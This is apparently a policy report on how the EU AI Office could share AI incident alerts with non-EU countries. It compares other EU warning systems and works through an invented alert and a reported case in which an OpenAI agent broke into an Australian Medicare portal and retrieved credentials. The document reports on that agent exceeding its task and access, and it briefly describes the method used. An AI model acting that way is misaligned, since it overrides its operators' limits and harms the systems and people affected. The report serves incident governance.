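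| Logs | Business secrets, personal data and evidence in open proceedings | Usually none, except extracts that the provider agrees to release and that contain no personal data | Paragraph 5 for necessary extracts, plus the data-transfer rules if personal data remains |
| Corrective measures | Little once the provider has told its customers, but an unannounced fix may reveal the weakness | A warning with general precautions, or the provider's consent for an unannounced fix | Paragraph 5 |

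## How EU alerts on food, medicines, disease and radiation reach other countries

The AI Office has no known arrangement for sending confidential incident details abroad, but other European bodies regularly warn non-member states about contaminated food, side effects of medicines, faulty medical devices, disease outbreaks and radiation. Comparing their five warning systems helps to separate the difficulties that come from the AI Act, which legislators could fix, from those that come from AI itself.

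### Food

The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) dates from 1979 and connects the member states' food authorities with the Commission. An alert usually starts when an inspector finds a problem with a product, or when a company finds one in its own checks and tells the authority. According to the European Commission's *About the notifications*, each member has a single national contact point, which enters alerts on a restricted online platform. The Commission then checks that the notification concerns food or feed safety and contains enough evidence.

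Under Article 50 of the EU's general food law of 2002, if a product under alert has gone to a non-member state, the Commission must give that country appropriate information. The AI Act contains no such duty.

Article 50 also lets non-member states and international organisations join the system by agreement. *Rapid alert system* (2020), on the UK's legislation website, requires these agreements to be based on reciprocity and to include confidentiality measures equivalent to the EU's. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part through the European Economic Area, and Switzerland takes part in some of the system through a veterinary agreement, according to EU Monitor's *Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed* (2012). The UK lost full access after Brexit and now receives notifications mainly when a product has come from or gone to Britain.

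Food alerts need little redaction because confidentiality is the exception. Article 52, reproduced in *Confidentiality rules for the rapid alert system* (2008), gives the public general access to the product's identity, the nature of the risk and the measure taken. Officials keep professional secrets confidential in justified cases, unless the public needs the information to protect its health. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, confidentiality is the default.

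The Commission works on global warnings with INFOSAN, a network of national food safety contacts that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run together. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) describes how, in late November 2025, routine checks at a Nestlé factory in the Netherlands found traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin, in infant formula. Nestlé stopped production and formally told the Dutch authorities and the Commission on 10 December, which led to the first RASFF entry. In January investigators traced the toxin to an oil from a Chinese supplier that several manufacturers used. The incident affected more than 60 countries, but the Commission knew of no confirmed severe illness.

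Roughly two weeks passed between Nestlé's discovery and its formal notice. Authorities can take even longer. In early June 2017, Belgium's food safety agency learned that eggs might contain fipronil, an insecticide banned for use on food animals. It entered an alert only on 20 July, and explained the delay by saying that prosecutors were investigating possible fraud. By August the eggs had reached Hong Kong. The AI Act also protects open investigations, so the AI Office could be tempted to wait too.

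The wider network that includes RASFF handled 10,490 notifications in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The total includes 594 notifications about pets, 929 about the welfare of other animals, and many that mattered only to member states, so it does not measure how many warnings were sent abroad.

### Medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects of medicines. Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025), drug companies and national authorities have 15 days to report a serious reaction to the database and 90 days to report one that is not serious.

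Article 28c of the EU's medicines regulation obliges EMA to make reports of suspected adverse reactions in the EU promptly available to the WHO. Since 2017 it has done this by regularly sending them to the WHO's Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the global database VigiBase, as EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* explains. The two bodies agreed the detailed conditions in an exchange of letters, updated them in 2020, and have since reviewed them twice without making changes.

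EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records 658,743 reports forwarded to the WHO in 2025, about 1,800 a day. They covered fewer patients than that, because one case can produce several reports.

EMA has decided field by field what may leave the EU. A full report has 272 fields, and the WHO receives 134 of them. These are the sections where the difference matters most:

| Section of the report | Fields in total | Fields the WHO receives |
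|---|---|---|
| Drug | 76 | 71 |
| Reaction | 21 | 18 |
| Patient | 96 | 16 |
| Test results | 13 | 0 |
| Narrative and comments | 7 | 0 |

The WHO therefore receives detailed information about the drug and the reaction but little about the patient. Regulators in non-member states can ask for the same 134 fields, for example while evaluating a safety problem, if EU data protection law allows the transfer. They can also search VigiBase.

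Very few of these reports amount to a warning. EMA and the national authorities search the database for patterns that may point to a new risk. In 2025 EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed patterns, and 26 of them led to new product information for doctors and patients. A Brazilian regulator would learn more from those 26 conclusions, which EMA publishes, than from hundreds of thousands of individual reports.

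In 2022 EMA discovered that some of the information it withheld from foreign authorities was reaching them through drug companies. It had given the companies access to full case narratives for safety assessments in Europe. Some companies that also had to report side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration sent it the narratives without removing personal data. US authorities then published the narratives on two public websites, according to EMA's letter to the companies, *International transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs originating from EudraVigilance* (2022).

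The American authorities took the affected fields offline on 18 November 2022. In its letter three weeks later, EMA told companies to leave out free text, to write "EU" instead of the member state, and to replace a drug's name with its active ingredients if the name would reveal the country. European regulators had no common rules for masking personal data until July 2025, according to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026). Senders must now mask 13 fields and leave another 11 blank before a report enters the database.

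EMA followed the rules in its transfers, but the companies gave the same information to a regulator with different publication practices. The same could easily happen with AI, because an American provider may have to report one incident to both the AI Office and a US state, and the Office can redact only its own copy.

### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 contains a clause, Article 109(4), that is nearly identical to Article 78(5) of the AI Act. These are the differences in wording:

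| Element | Medical devices, Article 109(4) | AI, Article 78(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | The Commission and the member states | The same |
| Need for the exchange | No condition | "where necessary" |
| Other agreements | No condition | "in accordance with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements" |
| Recipient | "regulatory authorities of third countries" | The same |
| Arrangement | "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements" | The same words, plus "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality" |

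The AI Act adds three conditions, any of which a provider could use to challenge a transfer. A device manufacturer would find it harder to argue that a foreign regulator did not need the information, because Article 109(4) doesn't mention need. The device rules also protect business secrets less strictly, since they allow disclosure in the public interest, while the AI Act refers only to the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive.

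Both laws also preserve the authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Act adds the words "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", which the device rules lack. If the drafters started from the older device rules, they added the phrase on purpose, which slightly supports a broad reading of the provision. But the phrase could refer to borders inside or outside the EU.

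Manufacturers of medical devices report serious incidents to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Act sets the same three limits for high-risk systems. If an authority thinks a problem matters elsewhere, it can send a report through an exchange organised by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group whose members include Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Officials choose which warnings to share, so the exchange does not carry every report. The forum does not appear to publish regular totals, so it is difficult to judge how much regulators use the exchange.

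The forum might be a more realistic model for AI than a UN agency. Regulators could start one without a treaty, and Article 78(5) already allows multilateral confidentiality arrangements.

### Disease outbreaks

National health authorities and the Commission enter alerts in the EU's Early Warning and Response System, which now operates under a 2022 regulation on serious cross-border health threats. An authority must enter an alert within 24 hours of learning of a threat that is unusual or serious, could affect more than one member state and may need an EU-level response.

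Member states, rather than the system itself, notify the WHO because they are among the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations, a treaty the EU has not joined. A government has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify the WHO if the event may be an international emergency. Under EU law, a member state that notifies the WHO must alert its EU partners at the same time. The WHO can then inform other countries in confidence. The sender limits personal data to what the recipients need, and the EU system has a separate channel for tracing the contacts of infected people.

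Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein use the EU system as members of the European Economic Area. The UK's 2020 trade agreement with the EU lets Britain ask for temporary access during a particular health threat, and it had this access for COVID-19. Temporary access is useful when the EU isn't ready to admit a country permanently.

The EU does not appear to publish a regular count of the outbreaks that member states report to the WHO.

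### Radiation

The Soviet government publicly admitted the Chernobyl accident only on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country must notify "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any state that an accident may physically affect. It must give the accident's time, location and nature, its known or assumed cause and its likely development. Recipients may use this information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

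A 1987 Council decision set up a parallel system inside the EU called ECURIE, which the Commission runs. A member state that takes widespread measures to protect its population from radiation must notify the Commission, which forwards the notification to the other member states. Switzerland and a few other non-member states also take part. The EU and IAEA systems use a common data format, so a country shouldn't have to describe the same accident twice.

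Euratom, the European atomic energy community, joined the 1986 convention in 2006 alongside the member states, so a European body can be a party to a global warning treaty in its own right. This is a stronger legal position than the EU has on disease, where it depends on its members to notify the WHO.

Real alerts are very rare, so most messages are exercises, which can cause confusion. After a coolant leak at the Krško nuclear power station in June 2008, Slovenia's first message to Austria described the event as an exercise. No radiation escaped, but the Commission's announcement of the alert briefly alarmed people across Europe.

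The more serious failure came in autumn 2017, when countries learned of a release of radioactive ruthenium-106 only because air monitoring stations across Europe detected it. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in most of Europe were harmless, so a government might have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

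### The five systems compared

| | Food | Medicines | Medical devices | Disease | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the alert | National food authority | Companies and national authorities | National authority, after the manufacturer's report | National health authority or the Commission | National authority |
| Information left out | Professional secrets, in justified cases | 138 of 272 fields, including all narratives | Confidential details, unless an arrangement covers the recipient | Personal data that recipients don't need | Usually little |
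| Legal basis for sending it abroad | Article 50 of the general food law | Article 28c of the medicines regulation | Article 109(4) for confidential details | International Health Regulations | 1986 convention |
| Who receives it | Country of destination, and INFOSAN in global cases | WHO centre in Uppsala, and other regulators on request | Regulators in the exchange | WHO, which can inform other countries | IAEA and states that may be affected |
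| Speed | "Immediately" between members | 15 or 90 days to reach the database, then "promptly" | 2 to 15 days for the manufacturer, then at the authority's discretion | 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify | "Forthwith" |
| Yearly volume | 10,490 notifications in the wider network in 2025, number sent abroad unclear | 658,743 reports to the WHO in 2025 | No regular public total | No regular public total | Very few real alerts |

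### Where AI is different

A food inspector who finds aflatoxin, a mould poison, in a shipment of nuts can compare the amount with a legal limit, and a laboratory in Brazil can repeat the test. AI incidents seldom produce a measurement that can be checked this way. After months of argument, lawyers still disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a serious incident.

Disease officials have a similar problem, because nobody can list a virus that has not appeared yet. Under the International Health Regulations, governments instead ask whether an event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A government must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. If "public health" were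 changed to "safety", the Hugging Face attack would probably meet the second and third criteria, since it was unexpected and the agents could have reached computers in any country. Nobody would first have to decide whether replacing some credentials counts as serious harm to property.

Public authorities report in the older systems, but drug companies and device makers also report on their own products, as AI companies do. The difference is that regulators in the older fields have other sources. Patients and consumers in Europe contributed 113,300 of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025. If a company hid a side effect, a doctor or patient might report it anyway, and if a country hid a nuclear accident, its neighbours' monitoring stations might detect it. The AI Office has no comparable source, as the German wiki incident showed.

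A national food authority can also test the product before it sends an alert. The AI Office can evaluate a model, but probably not within the first few days, so its early alerts would repeat the provider's claims. The Office would have to make this clear to recipients.

AI also lacks a counterpart to the WHO or the IAEA, but this may not be a serious obstacle. RASFF had been running for 25 years when INFOSAN started in 2004, and the device regulators exchange reports without a UN agency. Global bodies can also lose members. The United States, home to most of the leading AI providers, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. A regional system with a few bilateral arrangements would be a reasonable start for AI.

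Food alerts can be public because knowing that a batch of eggs contains fipronil doesn't help anyone poison more eggs, whereas the details of an AI attack may help someone repeat it. Device regulators face a similar problem when a pacemaker has a software weakness, but with AI it would be common. So even with better institutions, the AI Office couldn't copy the food system's openness, or the freedom that the nuclear convention gives recipients to use what they receive.

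Shipping records can also show that a batch of food went to Hong Kong, so the Commission knows whom to tell. The leading AI models are available in many countries at once, so literally applying a rule to notify countries of destination would send most AI alerts almost everywhere. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers knows where its customers are, and could tell the Office which countries use the affected product most.

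### What the AI Office could copy

EMA can send 1,800 reports a day because it decided once which fields it could share, rather than deciding again for each report. Its reports also follow a technical standard that European, American and Japanese regulators developed with industry, so computers in Uppsala can read them. The AI Office could mark each part of its reporting template as releasable, releasable under a confidentiality arrangement, or not releasable, and agree the markings with providers before the next incident.

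If the AI Office copied EMA's system, it would also need to write a short description of each incident for release. EMA withholds every narrative because the useful part of a report is the drug's name, while the patient's story is sensitive. In an AI incident the chain of events is often both useful and sensitive, and an alert that only named a model would give a grid operator little to act on. These descriptions would take longer to produce than a list of fields.

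Simultaneous notification would also work well for AI incidents. Member states notify the EU and the WHO of an event at the same time, without waiting for Brussels to finish its assessment. If the AI Office had partners abroad, it could tell them about an incident at the same time as it told the affected member state. A provider could likewise send one short notice to several intake points at once, if all of them could read the same form. Delays would then not add up, because no authority would have to wait for another to pass on the news.

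Exercises would take little effort. The Commission regularly tests whether radiation contacts answer its messages, and it could ask a few foreign authorities to respond to an invented AI incident. A test might reveal that a ministry's contact person had left, or that nobody there could open the file. The Krško mix-up is a good reason to display the word "exercise" prominently.

None of this would need new legislation, although sharing confidential details would need an arrangement under Article 78(5). However, only the Parliament and the Council could add the food law's duty to inform the country of destination to the AI Act. They could do so in a single sentence requiring the Commission to give appropriate information to any non-member state where a model involved in a serious incident was available and posed a similar risk. Article 78(4) would preserve that duty, and the word "appropriate"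 would let the Commission withhold details of an unfixed weakness. But the legislators may not want to reopen the Act so soon after the July 2026 amendments.

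## How an alert to a non-member state could be written and sent

The AI Act does not specify how the AI Office should write an alert, and the Commission does not appear to have published a form for one. Other authorities have partly solved the problem. Competition regulators ask companies for permission to share their documents, and cybersecurity teams label messages to limit how widely they are shared. The Office could combine these methods with redaction and standing confidentiality arrangements, and legislators could also require providers to notify affected countries directly.

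*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists four things an authority can do once it has a report: share the information, disclose it, audit the company or take regulatory action. Wei and Heim wrote for American policymakers, and nobody seems to have drafted a model alert from the AI Office to a foreign government. The sample alert to Brazil below is therefore invented and uses the power-operator example.

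### A redacted alert

Redaction is the only method that could work with every country on the first day, because no one has to sign an agreement first. Office staff would keep the parts of the provider's report that the recipient needs to protect itself and remove trade secrets, personal data and anything that would help an attacker.

In the example, the Office receives the provider's first report on Wednesday 3 March 2027. The provider gives this account. The European operator had turned on a setting called "automatic maintenance", which lets the agent install updates on control equipment without a person's approval. The agent opened a maintenance file, mistook one line for an instruction, and overwrote the software on one controller after another until none of them worked. A safeguard against repeated overwriting failed, and the provider doesn't yet know why. Operators in Brazil use the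 same setting.

The Office could send this alert the same day:

| Field | What Brazil receives | What the Office cut |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Real incident, not an exercise. Alert 1, 3 March 2027, 18:00 in Brussels (14:00 in Brasília) | Nothing |
| Source | The provider's report. The AI Office has not tested the model itself | Names of the provider's staff |
| Product | Name and version of the agent, and the model it runs on | Nothing, since both are on sale |
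| What happened | The agent damaged control equipment at a power operator in the EU. The operator could not repair it | The operator's name and country, and the sequence of events |
| Who is at risk | Any operator that has turned on automatic maintenance | The provider's customer list |
| What to do now | Turn the setting off. Have a person approve every change to control equipment. Keep the agent's logs | The type of file involved and the safeguard that failed |
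| What is unknown | The cause, and whether other products that use this model have the same fault | The provider's early theories |
| Handling | Pass this to power operators and their equipment suppliers. Do not publish it | Nothing |
| Contact | A telephone number that someone answers day and night. Next message by 5 March, even if there is no news | Nothing |

The EU AI Office could write an alert to a Portuguese-speaking non-member state in Portuguese, because it is an official EU language and the Commission has translators for it. An alert to Japan would probably take longer, since Japanese is not an official EU language.

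Brazil could act on this alert the same afternoon. Its operators would turn off one setting and approve updates by hand again, which takes more time but removes the danger.

But Brazilian officials could not find out whether the damage had already begun. An agent in São Paulo might have overwritten a backup controller the week before, and nobody would notice until the main controller failed. To check, an engineer would need to know what the agent does to a controller and what kind of file triggers it, but the Office cut both details from the alert. The officials also couldn't tell whether a rival company's agent, built on the same model, was dangerous.

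The alert in this example works as well as it does because operators can avoid the fault by changing a setting. If the fault were in the model itself and no setting controlled it, the Office could only advise operators to stop using the agent. A grid engineer who depends on the agent might reasonably refuse to do that based on a few lines that don't explain the cause.

Leaving out the technical details protects the provider's secrets and denies attackers a guide, but the protection against attackers doesn't last long. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions of a model on the provider's servers to find the weakness, as they can with a program that people run on their own machines. But they can try thousands of inputs until something works, and even the advice to turn off automatic maintenance hints at where to start. Secrecy is therefore most useful in the first few days, while operators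 are still changing the setting, and the case for withholding the details from Brazil gets weaker every day after that. A sensible Office would send the precaution on 3 March and plan to send the details once the operators had acted, as far as confidentiality law allowed.

The Office could also separate what triggers the fault from the traces it leaves behind. Cybersecurity teams do this routinely when they share "indicators of compromise", such as the names of files that an intruder creates. They often send a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. An operator can calculate hashes of its own files and look for a match, but can't reconstruct the original file from its hash. Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different hash, so this method would find exact copies of the damaged controller software but miss any variant.

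Redaction can also fail to hide the victim. If newspapers covered only one serious failure at a European power operator that week, "a power operator in the EU" is enough to identify the victim.

### The provider's consent

When two large companies merge, they often need approval from authorities in Brussels, Washington and Brasília at once. Each authority must normally keep the companies' documents secret from the others, so the companies sign waivers. A waiver states which authority may send what to whom, and the recipient agrees to protect the information. Companies sign because they want all the decisions at about the same time, without contradictory conditions.

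Waivers can be narrow. The International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, offers two waiver templates for cartel cases in which a company confesses in return for a smaller fine. One covers only procedure, such as the timing of raids, and the other also covers the substance of the confession.

The Commission could add a similar page to its template for incident reports. A provider would list the countries that could receive the information and choose whether to share only the model's name and the corrective measures, the chain of events as well, or everything, including the root cause analysis. It could sign the page before any incident occurred. The Code of Practice contains nothing like this, but signatories could adopt it without new legislation.

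If the provider in the example had agreed to share everything, the Office could have told Brazil on 3 March which type of file to look for and what the agent does to a controller. Brazilian engineers could then have checked their backup equipment.

The provider's consent covers only its own secrets, not the victim's identity or an open investigation. The method also depends most on the providers least likely to consent, because those with the most damaging incidents have the most to lose from wider disclosure. A Brazilian regulator might use the file to fine the provider, and might have no legal power to promise otherwise.

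Fear of fines discourages companies from granting waivers, just as it discourages frank reports. Wei and Heim found that older industries rarely use one system both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them. The Office would therefore probably get more waivers for alerts to a cybersecurity team than for alerts to a regulator that can impose fines. But the AI Act's clause on confidential exchanges mentions only regulators, so the recipient most acceptable to companies may be one the Office can alert only with their consent.

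### A standing confidentiality arrangement

Under an arrangement that met the conditions of Article 78, the Office could send Brazil the technical details without asking the provider each time. Officials would agree in advance who may read the messages and how they may use them.

The EU's competition agreement with Switzerland, in force since December 2014, lets the two sides exchange evidence without the company's consent, but only if both are investigating the same or related conduct. If the Commission copied that condition into an AI arrangement, it could not send the file to Brazil in the example, because nothing has happened there yet and nobody there is investigating. An arrangement for alerts would have to apply when the recipient faces a similar risk.

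Such arrangements also take time, even between authorities that already know each other well. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration signed their first confidentiality arrangement on medicines in 2003, but agreed only in 2017 on terms under which the American agency could give EU regulators complete inspection reports, including trade secrets.

An arrangement protects only the countries that have one. The Commission would probably start with governments it already trusts and works with, such as Canada and the UK, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most exposed power stations. Brazil could wait years for an arrangement and would depend on redacted alerts until then.

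### Handling labels

Cybersecurity teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Each label tells recipients how far they may pass a message on:

- RED: only the people who received it
- AMBER+STRICT: people in the recipient's own organisation who need to know
- AMBER: the same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know
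- GREEN: the recipient's wider professional community, but not the public
- CLEAR: anyone

Anyone who wants to share a message more widely must ask the sender first.

The alert to Brazil would carry the AMBER label. This works best if the recipient is a national cybersecurity team, because FIRST counts the organisations such a team protects as its clients, and these would include power operators. An official at a ministry might not be sure whether a private power company was a "client" of the ministry, so the sample includes a plain description of who may see it. RED would be the wrong choice because an official in Brasília could not pass the warning to the operators who need to turn off the setting.

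The Office could put two labels on one alert. It could mark the precaution GREEN, so that engineers can share it quickly, and mark an annex with file traces AMBER.

However, a label is only a request. FIRST states that the labels do not affect freedom of information laws, so a Brazilian journalist could still ask for the document. A label also does not allow the Office to send confidential information when Article 78 forbids it. The labels work mainly because cybersecurity teams depend on each other's messages every week, and a team that leaks stops receiving them. Alerts about AI incidents would be rare, at least at first, so the threat of being cut off would be weaker.

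### Notification by the provider

A provider could also write to the Brazilian authorities itself. Article 78 does not stop it from disclosing its own secrets, and it usually knows where its customers are. In the example, it could warn Brazil on 1 March, two days before its report to the Office is due.

At present, the provider would send such an alert only if it chose to. The EU has a partial precedent in the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to warn affected users as well as report to the authorities. Legislators could amend the AI Act to require providers to notify the authorities of any affected country, or signatories could add such a duty to the Code. OpenAI has supported something similar. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian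 parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and other countries.

One objection to having the provider send the alert is that it would be describing its own failure. It would decide which countries counted as affected and how serious the problem sounded, and it could send the notice to an address that nobody reads. The EU could reduce the first two problems by requiring the provider to copy the AI Office into every notice, so that staff there could check it against the provider's incident report and correct any discrepancies. Somebody would also have to keep a list of working addresses.

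A message from the Office would still be worth sending even if the provider had already written. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the official database and added information to another 7% that others had already filed.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's notice to the government shows what happens when there is no set method for writing and sending an alert.

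The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release and that lacked some of the usual safeguards. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics portal and read internal files. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models also retrieved data from the websites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department in ways the company had not intended.

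The best record of what followed is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Most of these dates come from a timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built from those messages. All dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
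| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |
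| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

Published accounts disagree about two of these dates, partly because of time zones. Most reports put the breach on 18 June, which is correct in California, where it was still late morning. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying it took "until September 10 before there was any notification at all", while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays *The Guardian*, dates the notice to mid-September. The email's recorded time shows that 10 September is correct, or the morning of 9 September in California. "Mid-September" is probably loose wording, though it would fit the day Services Australia confirmed the weakness.

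The often-quoted gap of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, mixes dates from the two time zones. The gap was 83 days in either one. OpenAI had apparently not documented the breach for the first 54 days, and for the other 29 it had documented the breach but not told Australia.

OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The company had a chance to raise the breach in person when Sam Altman, its chief executive, met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, in early September. Marles said that Altman did not mention it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised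 for the company's handling of the case.

On 16 September, after the email but before the public announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track". That is defensible for publication, because a public post can expose a weakness that the victim has not fixed yet, but it does not justify telling the victim slowly.

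### Did the AI Office know?

There is no public evidence that the AI Office knew about the Medicare breach before the Australian government announced it, or that OpenAI ever filed a report on it in Brussels. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, lists the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions as subjects of the Office's requests, but not the Medicare breach.

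The lack of a formal report would not prove that the Office was unaware. In a case involving RubyGems, a site that distributes Ruby software packages, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, although the company had submitted no official report. Something similar could have happened with Medicare, but nobody has said so.

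OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because the victim was outside the EU and the disputes about unreleased models and slight harm apply here too. This would be one of the Commission's weaker cases.

### What each method would have changed

If the AI Office knew nothing about the breach, redaction, consent, a confidentiality arrangement and handling labels would have made no difference, because there would have been no report to apply them to. Only a duty on OpenAI to notify Australia directly would have helped. Under the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, counted from 12 August, the notice would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the email arrived. No notification rule would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

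Suppose instead that OpenAI had reported the breach to the Office by 17 August. A redacted alert would have suited this case poorly, because Australia was the victim and had to find a weakness in its own server. OpenAI's email named an affected page and explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. Even with that information, Services Australia needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness. If an alert had warned only of unauthorised access to a government health website, the agency's staff might have searched for weeks.

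The Office would have had little reason to leave out the method, since the weak server belonged to the recipient. A sensible rule would be to redact lightly when writing to the victim and more heavily when warning countries that might be affected next.

Consent would probably have been easy to get, because OpenAI's email offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but it might have come late. A company that wanted to finish its investigation before writing to the Australian government might also have asked the AI Office to wait. A waiver signed in advance would have taken away OpenAI's choice of when to consent.

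The main benefit of a standing arrangement would have been a named contact. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that attracts hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Officials then took until about 19 September to inform the national cybersecurity coordinator. An alert from a known sender to the coordinator's own duty desk would have saved most of those nine days, and a phone call from OpenAI could have done the same.

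Labels would have mattered less. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. A label with an agreed release date could have eased that worry, but Canberra would not have learned of the breach any sooner.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes a planned task force, with independent Australian experts, that will work on better notification. Kwon told the inquiry the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI's first notice supports his point, because a month of checking had not made it accurate. In that email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. According to IT-Online's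 account of OpenAI's 28 September statement, the model did retrieve credentials. Unless OpenAI had corrected the point privately, Australian officials went 18 days without being told to change them.

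## Who outside the EU could receive alerts and send them back

In the power-operator example, the AI Office would have to decide whom to call. The national institute that tests AI models is often the wrong choice, because these institutes don't normally warn power stations.

The Office already meets the American, British, Japanese and Australian institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes. Members compare testing methods there, but the network has no publicly known secure channel for incident files. None of the bodies in the table appears to be legally required to give the EU information in return for an alert, so the last column lists what each might offer.

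| Possible recipient | Power over AI companies | Handling of a confidential alert | What it could send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | None | Can withhold trade secrets from the public, but Congress can ask for documents | Test results, and incidents that companies report voluntarily |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Political pressure, with no published penalties | Its head runs the intelligence services and can classify documents | Reports under a process it is still designing |
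| UK AI Security Institute | None | Its department can withhold information received in confidence from abroad | Test results and advice |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None | Would need an agreement, probably with a ministry | Test results and advice |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Little, since it is not a regulator | Works with secret material every day | Evidence from victims of attacks |
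| China's agencies | Extensive, but split between several bodies | The EU could hardly check it | Unclear |

### The United States

The Commerce Department's testing centre is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI. In an essay published in Slovene by the newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million. The British institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

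On 16 October 2026 CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should share "control incidents" and near misses with CAISSI and with a centre at the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not anyone is harmed. The German wiki would probably qualify. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the American guidance also covers near misses, so if companies cooperate, the US government could receive early warnings that the EU does not.

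The Super Intelligence Force has more political weight. Trump created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). They are due by 1 February 2027. Days after its creation, the Force told companies that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Anadolu Agency, found no explanation of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that did not report. On 17 October Clayton still said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer. On 12 November he briefed the Force on progress towards national standards, according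 to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*.

American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and classified papers, so journalists would have trouble getting an alert from either body. Accidental disclosures still happen, as in 2022, when American authorities put European patients' case narratives online. A European official might also hesitate to describe an unfixed weakness to an organisation whose head oversees the American spy agencies, since those agencies hack foreign computers.

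The best American recipient for the power-operator alert is probably the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It already issues joint warnings with European cybersecurity authorities and has contacts at power companies. CAISI could receive a copy and test the model.

### Britain, Japan and Australia

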